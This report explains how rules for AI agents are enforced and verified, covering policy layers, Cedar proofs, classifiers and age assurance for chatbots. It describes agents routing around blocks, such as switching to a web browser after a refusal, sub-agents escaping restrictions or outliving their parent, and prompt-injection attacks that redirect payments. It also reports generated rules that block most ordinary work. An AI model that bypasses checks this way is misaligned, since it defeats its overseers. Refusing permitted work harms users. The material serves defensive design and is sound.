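An agent may start sub-agents to do parts of a task, and these don't necessarily inherit its restrictions. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that a standard installation of the open-source agent OpenClaw did not confine sub-agents to the resources their role required. The weakness persisted with models from five other companies, which suggests the framework is the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another failure, in which sub-agents keep running unseen after somebody stops the agent supervising them.

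The usual solution is for a sub-agent to inherit its parent's restrictions. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that sub-agents in its coding agent, Codex, inherit the current sandbox policy. ActPlane has the kernel enforce a similar rule for processes, so a child process gets all its parent's rules and can add more but can't remove any. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* goes further and recommends giving each sub-agent less authority than its parent and requiring a new authorisation at every privileged step. For example, a sub-agent looking up recipes doesn't need access to the school records, even if the assistant that started it is allowed to read them.

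### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the 15-year-old asks for a younger sibling's counselling notes. The reply "You may not read this" reveals that the notes exist, and the assistant could then mention them to a friend. Information-flow labels miss this leak because the refused call returned no data to label. *Causality Laundering* describes this kind of leak and addresses it by recording each refusal as an event. ARM, its proxy for tool calls, treats the next call as possibly influenced by the refusal and applies stricter rules to it. This will sometimes flag a harmless call only because it followed a refusal.

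One could instead give the same bare refusal whether or not the notes exist, but this may make the agent less likely to comply. When Zheng and colleagues removed the explanations from ActPlane's refusals, the agent went on to comply after 31% of detected violations, down from 98%. For most rules, explaining the refusal matters more than secrecy, but probably not for records whose existence is private.

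### Classifiers and prompts have routes too

A classifier scores only the text it receives. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in a chain of agents, its input checks run only on the first agent and its output checks only on the one that gives the final answer. Tool checks run only on the tools developers attach them to, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* adds that the built-in tools for running commands, controlling a computer and editing files don't use them. By default, the input check runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have used a tool when the check fails. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect, which is also where a policy layer belongs.

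A judge model can't see what happens inside a program that a tool starts. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it failed on these hidden actions, as did the deterministic checks on tool calls.

Coverage is easier for classifiers under Rule C. The harness delivers every reply, so an output classifier at that point covers nearly all of the conversation. It misses content that leaves by another route, such as a romantic story that the assistant saves as a file or sends through the messaging tool.

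A system prompt covers more actions than deterministic enforcement or a classifier, because it can influence the model whichever way it chooses to act, including ways the prompt's author never thought of. But the model can still disobey the prompt, and the prompt cannot influence a script that is already running.

### Rule A and the web browser

If the household assistant also has a web browser, the check on the play tool still blocks the nine-year-old's request for a horror film, but the assistant can open a video site and play the film there. This can happen without an attack, because an agent that meets a refusal often looks for another way to do what the user asked.

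The browser call may even pass through the policy layer, but no rule there covers the address it contains. *CONTINUITY* (2026) recommends that reviewers test which effects an agent can produce, not only the names of its registered tools. Here the effect is a film on the screen, and Rule A covers only one of the tools that can produce it. Anthropic similarly warns users of coding agents that restricting the web-fetching tool doesn't stop an agent from reaching the web if it can also run commands.

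Removing the browser from children's sessions closes the route, but it also rules out help with homework that needs the web. A list of permitted sites keeps some of that help. OpenAI uses this approach for Codex internally, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. But a site list is coarser than Rule A. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, filters by site name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so such a filter can't tell a cartoon from a horror film on the same site. The parent would have to block the whole site or rely on the site's own children's mode.

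Rule B has the same gap. The assistant can type a sentence from a school report into a web form, so the layer has to treat the browser as a way to send data as well as read it.

### What an operator would have to publish

A claim that a product "checks every action" is hard to test without a list of the actions. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a control built into an operating system, originally claimed that the control covered all 123 paths. The author later used a program to list the paths, found that only 43 of 59 went through the control, and withdrew the claim. The corrected version names six system-call paths that still have no check.

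So the operator would have to start from the effects a rule is meant to stop, list every known route to each, and give its status. *ZeroGate* (2026) insists on leaving uncovered routes out of the claim. It also points out that a trial run that only logs decisions can't show that the control prevents anything. Each covered route therefore needs a test in which somebody attempts the forbidden action by that route, as *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out for files, commands, networks and delegation. For Rule A, such a statement might begin like this:

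| Route to a film | Status in a child's session | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Play tool | Checked | Request a film rated 15 for the nine-year-old |
| Web browser | Removed | Call the browser anyway |
| Scheduled playback | Checked again at the start time | Schedule the same film |
| Sub-agent | Inherits the child's age and rules | Have a sub-agent request the film |
| The television's own remote | Not covered | None |

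Some organisations already publish parts of this. Anthropic lists tools that its sandbox doesn't cover, and the University of Vermont gives Claude Code users a table of which control governs what. Neither is a test result. To get one, the operator would need a record of the outcome from something other than the control, such as Toyoda and colleagues' kernel sensor or, for films, a look at the screen.

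The statement would also need to include the versions of the harness, the control and the operating system, and what happens when the control fails to start. ActPlane's kernel programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. A routine system update could therefore remove the check, so the operator would have to repeat the tests after each update.

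## How enforcement guarantees are specified and verified

Suppose every route to a film in the household now passes through the policy layer. A vendor might then describe Rule A, which bars titles rated above the user's age, as guaranteed. That word merges four separate claims, and any of them can be false while the rest are true:

| Claim | Example of failure under Rule A | Methods that bear on it |
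|---|---|---|
| Meaning: the written rule expresses what its author wanted | The parent never meant to stop the nine-year-old from watching a film rated 12 with the whole family | Asking the author about worked cases |
| Translation: the machine rule matches the written rule | A programmer writes `<` instead of `<=` | Review, tests, replay of past calls, search by a solver |
| Engine: the software applies the machine rule correctly | A bug makes some comparisons come out wrong | Proof, and comparison with a second implementation |
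| Facts: the data that the rule reads is true | The catalogue gives an adult film the rating 8 | Audits of each data source, age assurance |

A proof can nearly settle the engine claim. It can settle the translation only if someone has stated exactly what the rule must achieve, and it can't establish the meaning or the facts.

### Compiling a written policy into gates

Most companies' policies exist as prose, and somebody has to turn them into machine rules. *NOMOS* presents a compiler that does this for tool calls in four steps:

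1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to pick conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared, and it goes through the policy five times.
3. A program checks each candidate against the tools' published descriptions, and repairs or rejects those that could never work. A majority vote over the five passes removes unstable candidates.
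4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The finished gate calls no model and takes a few microseconds per decision.

On the airline and retail policies in tau²-bench, the third step repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates because of structural faults. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. An airline candidate would have required the customer's approval before the agent looked up a flight's status. When the developers switched off all the checks on a fixed pool of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A stronger model made two of the same kinds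 of mistake.

These checks establish that a rule can operate, but not that it is the right rule. A telecoms policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. That rule passed every structural check. The developers caught the error by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay is exact and takes little compute because the gate is deterministic, but this version detects only refusals of useful work, so a rule that is too loose would pass.

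The developers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules to avoid evaluating the gate against its own rules. The table gives the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent also became more consistent. Its chance of completing a task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%, while the retail agent's results hardly changed.

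The remaining errors fall under different claims. More than half of the 40 retail violations involved two clauses that no compiled rule covered, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The translation omitted both clauses, and the gate does not flag such omissions.

Another rule was too broad. The compiler turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a ban on all changes to such reservations, although the policy lets these passengers change cabin. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the scoring counted some permitted upgrades as violations. This accounted for only 10 of the 234 airline violations, but it shows that a compiled rule can match the hand-written one and still be wrong.

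The developers also had a judge model review 160 of the calls, and it agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were the judge's mistakes about facts that the transcript settled. Another 43 came from different readings of the policy, and most of those were about whether a customer's "yes" covers a whole batch of changes or only the next one. Under the batch reading, the ungated airline agent's violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. A compiler can't determine which reading the airline intended, so someone at the airline has to decide and, preferably, write the decision down.

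On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate reduced successful prompt injections from 46.5% to zero by the benchmark's scoring. In 8 of 288 tests, however, the agent obeyed an injected payment request and sent money to someone the user had paid before. The written policy bans changes the user never asked for, but the machine condition treats any payment to a known payee as requested. On the Slack tasks, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. The Slack rule blocks actions involving any channel, person or link the user did not name, and much of the legitimate work requires the agent to act on things it finds by reading. The developers wrote that policy themselves because AgentDojo has none, and a business that saw these results would probably want a different rule.

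### Generated rules and their critics

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method for translating written instructions into Cedar. A program first uses the tool definitions to derive a schema, a formal description of the tools and their data. A generator model then writes Cedar rules from the agent's instructions and the policy documents. A hard verifier, an ordinary program, checks the draft for syntax errors, departures from the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. A soft critic, made of two judge-model calls, compares the draft's meaning with the source text. The generator revises the rules using feedback from the verifier and the critic.

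They tested the result on MedAgentBench, where agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used 88 rules from Hong and colleagues, who had turned 23 of them into code by hand. They then replayed recorded runs through the generated rules. In some runs, adversarial prompts pushed the agent to break the policy. The generated rules blocked all 99 of these runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

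On the ordinary tasks, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs that contained a write. A policy that refused every write would have done as well in this test. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. But Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much work an agent could still do under the rules, so the results don't show whether the rules are thorough or far too strict.

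The generated policies are described as formally verified, but the hard verifier shows only that the rules are well formed and can take effect. Only the soft critic compares them with the original text, and it can make the same kinds of errors as any other judge model. Cedar rules are short enough for an inspector to read, which is the best protection against those errors.

### VeriGuard's contracts

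Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. Their system has a language model write each policy as a short Python function $p$, together with a contract made up of preconditions and postconditions:

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\;p\;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds when $p$ starts, then $p$ finishes and $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. For Rule A, the precondition might be that the age and the rating are whole numbers. The postcondition might be that whenever $p$ returns "allow", the rating is no higher than the age.

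The system first lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. This is one of the few steps in any of these systems that concerns what the request means. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading. It then generates ordinary tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again.

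On the ASB benchmark, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded against four undefended models, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A judge model that received the same information also stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the judge. In a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made every decision correctly. In a test of rules for web browsing, it missed at most 1% of violations, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong.

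These scores don't measure what the proof contributed. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added the verifier. The proof may well be valuable because it covers inputs that no benchmark contains, but this experiment could not measure that. They also found that the harness must act on a correct verdict, because 11.9% of attacks succeeded when the system only warned the agent and asked for a new plan.

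The method still relies on two language models. One writes the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues accept that a user must confirm that it matches the user's intent. The other reads the agent's text at run time and fills in the function's arguments. In the example they give that model, the text contains one recipient's email address and only the other's name, yet the expected output lists an address for both. If the household assistant obtained the user's age this way, the function could be proven correct and still use an age that a model had guessed.

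### Searching for a request that the policy wrongly allows

Cedar's tools can prove properties of a policy without needing a model to write a contract. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues limited the language so that a program can translate every policy into logic exactly (*Cedar*, 2024). A solver can then examine all possible requests at once.

To check a property, a developer has the solver search for a request that the policy allows but the property forbids. Any such request is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every request, including those nobody thought to test.

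Take Rule A, with a schema in which a user's age is optional because visitors may not have one:

```
entity User { age?: Long };
entity Film { minimumAge: Long };
action play appliesTo { principal: User, resource: Film };
```

A developer writes the rule as a prohibition. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against the schema, rejects a rule that reads an optional age without first checking that it exists. The developer therefore adds `principal has age`, and the validator accepts the result:

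```
permit (principal, action == Action::"play", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"play", resource)
when { principal has age && resource.minimumAge > principal.age };
```

Let $h$ mean that the account has an age, and let $a$ be that age and $m$ the film's minimum age. The policy allows the film when

$$\neg(h\wedge m>a)$$

The property is that a film plays only if the user has an age and the age is high enough. A request breaks it when

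$$\neg(h\wedge m\le a)$$

The solver searches for values that make both lines true. If every user has an age, $h$ is true, so the first line requires $m\le a$ and the second requires $m>a$. No values satisfy both, so the property holds for all known ages and all ratings.

Without that assumption, the solver can make $h$ false, and both lines become true for any rating. The counterexample is a user with no age, like the visiting cousin, and a film rated, say, 18. If the developer writes Rule A as a permission instead, the policy allows the film only when $h\wedge m\le a$. This contradicts the second line, so the solver finds no counterexample.

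The solver searches only the cases that the schema allows. If the developer declares that every account has an age, the validator accepts a rule that reads the age without checking that it exists, and the solver never tests an account without one. The analysis then reports that the property holds. When the cousin's account has no age, the engine ignores the failing prohibition and the film plays, unless the household's data was checked against the schema beforehand.

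Developers can also use the solver to compare two policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose developer splits one long rule into three shorter ones. The original rule let people see their own photos and any public photo. One of the new rules forbids viewing private photos, so owners can no longer open their own private photos, and the solver's comparison shows that the new version is less permissive. For Rule A, a developer could compare the careless version with the permission and find that the careless version allows more.

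This kind of analysis is useful only if its translation into logic is correct. Torlak (2026) proved this in *SymCert* using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If the analysis reports no violation, none exists, and if it reports one, it can produce a real request that shows it. To produce that request, the software must repair the solver's raw answer when it describes impossible data, such as a category of courses that is its own ancestor. The proofs depend on the solver being correct. Each query took less than 60 milliseconds in total, and the analysis found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications.

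Developers still have to choose which properties to check. The solver found the cousin because somebody had specified that a film needs a known age. If nobody had, comparing the policy with a second version with the same mistake would have shown that the two were equivalent.

### How far the engine is proved

A correct rule still needs an engine that applies it correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote the core of the engine twice. They wrote a simple model in about 1,700 lines of Lean, and the production code in nearly 16,000 lines of Rust, including parts with no Lean counterpart.

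Proofs about the Lean model show that it denies requests by default, lets prohibitions override permissions, and gives the same decision regardless of policy order. They also show that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error when run, such as reading an attribute that doesn't exist, as long as requests and data conform to the schema.

These proofs don't apply directly to the Rust code that customers run, so the developers use differential testing to check that it behaves like the Lean version. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, gives them to both versions and reports any disagreement. The developers considered running the Lean version in production or verifying the Rust code itself, but judged the available tools too immature for either.

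Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various components. In one of these, the validator mishandled some expressions that check whether an attribute exists. Rule A needs this kind of expression for the cousin. Random testing also missed at least nine bugs. One was an error in the operator that checks group membership, which many access rules use. Another made the validator run forever on rare inputs, and the developers found it only when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. Most of the others were in parsers and programming interfaces that the tests did not cover properly.

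The developers have fixed all of these. Together, the proofs about the model and the tests of the product are strong evidence, probably better than most access-control software has. But when Mondl and colleagues call Cedar formally verified, they don't mention that the product itself has been tested, not proved correct.

### Tether's theorems

The *Tether* prototype runs its Lean definitions directly, so there is no gap between the formal model and the running code. A faster version in another language would reintroduce that gap, and the paper suggests differential testing for that case.

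Let $S$ be the security state, meaning the labels on all data, the label of the agent's context and the agent's privileges. Let $\delta(S,a)$ be the state after action $a$. Under policy $\Pi$, the monitor moves to

$$\hat\delta_\Pi(S,a)=\begin{cases}\delta(S,a)&\text{if }\Pi\text{ allows }a\text{ in }S\\ S&\text{if }\Pi\text{ denies it}\end{cases}$$

The developers proved four theorems, which hold for every policy in the language:

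- A denial overrides. If one of a policy's own rules denies an action, adding more permissive rules cannot reverse the denial.
- Nobody can bypass a required policy. A policy can declare that another one must also agree, and nothing in the first can then allow what the second denies.
- Order does not matter. Rearranging the rules or the policies they refer to leaves every decision the same.
- A denied action changes nothing in the security state, so a failed attempt can't lower a label or raise a privilege.

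The second theorem would suit a household in which a parent sets the basic rules and an app developer adds others. The parent could require Rule B, which keeps school records inside the household, and no later rule from the developer could weaken it.

These theorems prevent surprises when people combine rules, but they do not make a policy a good one. A policy that allows everything satisfies all four. Tether's developers therefore also proved seven properties of the particular 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context, provided that the context contains none at the start. For a property of this kind, one defines a set of bad states and proves that no sequence of actions $\bar a$, however long, leads to one:

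$$\forall \bar a:\ \neg\,\text{bad}\big(\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0,\bar a)\big)$$

The proof works by induction, showing that the starting state $S_0$ is acceptable and that no permitted action leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. Cedar's analysis examines one request at a time, so it can't express properties like this about a whole history.

A language model helped write Tether's proofs. This does not weaken them, because Lean's small proof checker rejects any invalid step. People still have to read each theorem's statement, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

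### What the proofs assume

These proofs all concern a mathematical model of a system and depend on a trusted base of hardware, software and data. Tether's trusted base includes the operating system kernel, the software that records system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. If the file layer failed to discard a denied command's changes, the real files would change, but the theorem about denied actions would still hold for the recorded labels. VeriGuard's proofs depend on Nagini, and Cedar's analysis depends on the solver. Any claim about real actions also requires every action to reach the check, which only tests of each route can establish.

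The proofs also assume that the actions in the formal model match what happens on the real system. Tether has to infer from system calls that a program copied a file, and there are many ways to copy one. Its developers tested this inference by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each operation with a randomly chosen method, and comparing the resulting labels and decisions with the expected ones. These tests and a live attacking agent exposed gaps, such as hard links, which give one file two names. Tether blocks some methods it cannot trace, including shared memory. Random tests reduce the risk that Tether misses a method, but nobody has proved that it covers them all.

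The corresponding assumption for the play tool is that the catalogue number the layer checks identifies the film that appears on the screen.

The last assumption is that the attributes are true. The banking rule from *NOMOS* allows payments to people in the account's transaction history. An attacker could become someone the rule allows the user to pay by sending the user a small payment, without planting any instructions. The gate would then apply the rule correctly to a history the attacker had altered. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the zero in its results doesn't cover this case. The developers recommend treating any rule that trusts such records as a possible route for attack and restricting it, for example by asking the user to confirm.

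### Statistical evidence for classifiers and prompts

Nobody has a comparable proof for a classifier or a system prompt, because nobody can write down exactly which texts are romantic or how a model will respond to them. Developers have to rely on tests, and even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty.

Suppose a classifier for Rule C, the ban on romantic role-play with under-18s, receives $n$ forbidden messages and catches them all. Assume that the tests are independent and that the messages are like those it will meet in use. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is at least 5% satisfies

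$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses nothing in $n$ tests, the developer can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about $3/n$. This bound is 1% after 300 tests without a miss and 0.1% after 3,000. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than one message in a million would take about three million tests without a miss. A single miss in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

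The same calculation works for a system prompt, counting violations instead of misses. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in testing, which puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on its miss rate for similar attacks, while its proofs cover every sequence of actions in the model.

Counting related tests as independent makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against a Claude model, and none succeeded. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate, while counting only the 72 scenarios gives about 4%. The right figure lies somewhere between the two, because ten runs of one scenario mostly repeat the same test. A test set of teenagers' messages has the same problem if it contains many rewordings of a few conversations.

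The bound doesn't hold against an adversary, because it describes the average miss rate over messages like those in the test. Suppose the classifier misses one odd phrasing that appears in only one message in a million. Three thousand random test messages would almost certainly not include it, and the bound of 0.1% would be correct for ordinary users. But a teenager who discovers the phrasing can use it every time, which makes the miss rate for that user 100%. Conformal calibration fails for the same reason, as Ray's test with added text showed. Tests by people trying to break the system are still useful, but they measure how much effort an attack takes rather than how often attacks will succeed.

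A model update also voids the bound, even if the new model is better, because the tests measured a different system. *NOMOS* compares its gate with a judge model that reads the conversation before each change the agent makes. When the judge's model was replaced with a local one, the chance that the agent would complete a task five times in a row fell from 38% to 16%. A new system prompt, a different threshold or a change in who uses the product can have a similar effect. An operator who wants to keep a bound has to keep the version constant and repeat the tests after any update.

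A policy layer's guarantee still holds when the agent model changes, because the proofs and checks behind it don't involve the model. When the agent was switched to Llama-3.3-70B under the same banking rules, the gate from *NOMOS* again blocked every payment to the attacker's account. However, the share of tests in which the agent sent injected payments to people the user had paid before, which the rules allowed, rose from 2.8% to 7.9%.

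| Control | Form of the guarantee | Evidence | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and training | A violation rate on cases like those tested, with no limit on any single action | Repeated runs against the developer's own rules; at most about $3/n$ after $n$ clean independent tests | A new model or prompt, unfamiliar situations, an attacker who searches for wording that works |
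| Classifier or judge model | Miss and false-block rates at a stated threshold | Labelled examples, the $3/n$ bound, calibration | Messages unlike the examples, an adaptive attacker, a change to the classifier or its threshold |
| Policy layer | No action that reaches the check runs unless the machine rules allow it | Proofs about the rules and the engine, differential testing, replay of past calls, tests of each route | A wrong translation, a false or missing attribute, a route around the check, a fault in the trusted base |

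## How a system learns a user's age, and what its errors do to the guarantee

Rule A compares a film's rating with the age in the household account. In a home, a parent can type that age in. A chatbot that anyone can open on a phone has to get it some other way, and the available methods establish rather different things:

| Source of the age | What it establishes | How a child gets past it | What the user gives up |
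|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What somebody typed | Types an earlier birth year | A date of birth |
| Estimate from behaviour | That the account's use resembles an adult's or a minor's | Often by doing nothing, because the estimate is wrong | Continuing analysis of habits and topics |
| Estimate from a face | That the face at the camera looks old enough | Looks older, or has someone older pose | An image of the face |
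| Identity document | The date of birth of the document's owner | Uses an account that an adult has verified | Name, photograph and date of birth |
| Parent's settings | What the parent says | Never links the account, or unlinks it | A link between two accounts |
| Device or app-store signal | Whatever someone told the device | Uses a different or older device | An age bracket, sent to apps |

### What the methods prove

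Asking users to state their age is the cheapest method and the easiest to defeat. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) notes that children often lie about their age online. It also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission accused TikTok, in 2019 and again in 2024, of knowing about millions of child users and failing to remove them.

An estimate from a face has a margin of error, so the operator has to choose a pass mark $T$. Suppose the estimates for a person of true age $a$ follow a bell curve around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ years. The chance of passing is then

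$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented $\sigma$ of four years, the results look like this:

| True age | Passes with a mark of 18 | Passes with a mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 17 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

An age threshold of 25 stops nearly all minors, but it also stops about nine in ten 20-year-olds, who then have to show a document.

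An identity document gives an actual date of birth, but the operator still has to check that the document belongs to the person using the account. OpenAI leaves this to a company called Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. When it asks for an ID, it checks that the selfie matches the ID photograph. Persona deletes the images within seven days and never shares them with OpenAI, which receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The page gives no error rate for either check.

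Once an adult has verified an account, OpenAI stops running age prediction on it. If a nine-year-old then uses that account on a parent's tablet, the system still relies on the parent's date of birth, and age prediction is no longer running to detect the error.

Parents know their children's ages, so their settings could be the most accurate source, but it is difficult to get parents involved. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for children, reports that OpenAI requires parental permission for users under 18 but doesn't verify it at sign-up. Teenagers choose whether to link their account to a parent's, and they can end the link at any time. Common Sense Media had previously warned that most families get little benefit from such controls, based mainly on evidence from social media, where parents tend to find the settings confusing or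 never turn them on.

A parent's settings can also depend on other facts that the child controls. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours lock a linked teenager out at times the parent chooses. The testers found no way around them within the app, but a teenager can get back in by changing the device's time zone. Changes to parental controls also may not take effect at once, and some apply only to new conversations, according to a warning in OpenAI's documentation reported in TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

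A device or an app store can ask for the user's age once and pass it to every app. Educated Guesswork's *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, a critique of US laws on such signals, quotes a California law that requires operating systems to ask the account holder for the user's age or date of birth during set-up. The account holder only has to state the age, so apps receive an unverified declaration. It is more reliable than a declaration made directly to the app only if a parent, rather than the teenager, set up the phone.

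Many devices will send no age signal for years. Over 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer receive even security updates, so Google has no practical way to add the feature to them. An app on such a phone receives no age, and a carelessly written prohibition allows the action when the age is missing.

Signals of this kind usually carry an age bracket, which protects privacy but makes Rule A too strict for some users. If the layer receives only the bracket 13 to 17, it has to treat the user as 13, so a 15-year-old can't watch a film rated 15. The privacy benefit also shrinks if every app has to request the bracket. Educated Guesswork points out that a law in Utah and a bill in New York would require this even of calculators and weather apps, which have no use for it. Figueira and colleagues describe a less intrusive design, a reusable age token. The user proves their age on their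 own device, and the device gives each service only a flag such as "over 18".

### An audit of five chatbots

A chatbot can also get information about a user's age from what the user says. Figueira and colleagues tested whether chatbots detect a child's age in conversation and how they respond. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 scripted chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google lets them use Gemini through a parent-supervised account.

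The researchers wrote messages for children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, and for a teenager and an adult. Some of the children's messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year, while others only implied an age through a homework question, a television programme or a video game. The spelling matched the age, so the youngest child's messages were full of mistakes. After each message, a script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, it asked for a short poem about dogs to check whether the chat was still open.

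Some chats contained a single clue, while others went through the whole list, starting with the implied clues. The researchers ran each chat three times and counted a guess as correct if it fell in the right age group: under 13, 13 to 17, or adult.

| | Correct with one clue | Correct over a longer chat |
|---|---|---|
| Child, age stated | 93% | 99% |
| Child, age implied | 19% | 30% on average, 42% after the last implied clue |
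| Teenager, age implied | 78% | 87% |
| Adult, age implied | 79% | 99% |

The averages for implied ages hide a large difference between children. After the last implied clue, the chatbots placed the five-year-old correctly in 10 of 15 chats, but the 11-year-old in only one of 15. Spelling probably accounts for much of the difference. An 11-year-old who spells well and asks about cells for a science project could easily be mistaken for a 14-year-old.

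None of the 720 chats with a child ended in a block. In two of them, the chatbot suggested talking to a trusted adult, but neither mentioned parental consent or said that the child should not be there.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance" about users' ages. Some chatbots wrote in a childish style to a user they declined to identify as a child, and they were more willing to guess the ages of older users. This is suggestive, but some of it could have a more ordinary explanation. A chatbot that guesses "adult" whenever it is unsure will get most adults right and most children wrong, even if it isn't avoiding the subject. In one chat, ChatGPT told a user born in July 2020 that they were five, then changed the answer to 16 "because it's 2026", which could be an arithmetic error.

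The researchers invented the messages because they knew of no collection of real children's chats. They also used the chatbots without logging in, since the study would otherwise have needed over a thousand accounts. The results therefore don't cover systems that estimate age from an account's history.

### From noticing an age to acting on it

Each of these chatbots was, in effect, fairly good at detecting stated ages. The age appeared in the model's reply, but no program stored it where a rule could read it, and no rule closed the chat. Without an enforcement step, even an accurate detector does not restrict what a user can do.

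Figueira and colleagues built a gate with Google's Gemini 3 to show that one was feasible. They instructed the model to keep a running estimate of the user's age, without drawing hasty conclusions from implied clues. Once confident that the user was under 13, the model should suggest talking to a parent and end the chat. With every reply, it should also send an administrator its estimate, its confidence and its reasons.

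In chats with a single stated age, the gate blocked the child in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was a sixth grader whose age the model estimated as possibly 13. In chats with a single implied clue, the gate blocked the child in 6 of 72 cases, all involving the five-year-old. In the longer chats, it blocked every child before the fourth request for an age estimate, while the clues were still only implied.

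That is a large improvement over a page of instructions, but the gate is still a system prompt and has the same weaknesses. It works only if the model ends the chat each time, and a new chat presumably starts with no estimate. The test also included no 12-year-olds, and its examples for teenagers concern advanced exams and school sports teams, so it provides little evidence about false blocks near the boundary. In a more reliable version, a program would read the model's estimate, store it with the account and refuse further messages. Blocking would then no longer depend on the model ending the chat, though the estimate could still be wrong.

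Such a program would need a rule about which claims to believe. A child can falsely claim to be older, which is a good reason not to let the conversation raise a stored age. A claim to be younger can only add restrictions. Progent uses the same asymmetry when it lets a policy shrink at once but requires approval for anything else. If the stored age is $a$ and the user claims to be $a'$, the program could set

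$$a \leftarrow \min(a, a')$$

and require verification before raising it again. The cost would fall on adults who were joking, playing a part or pasting in a child's homework question, and they would need a quick way to appeal.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would estimate whether each ChatGPT user was under 18 and would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. It began rolling this out in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics of conversation.

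If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. OpenAI says it also applies these restrictions by default when it is unsure of the user's age or has incomplete information. Since August, the restrictions have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters and features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age in that range, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, enters it automatically. An adult placed there by mistake keeps their account and can leave by verifying their age with Persona.

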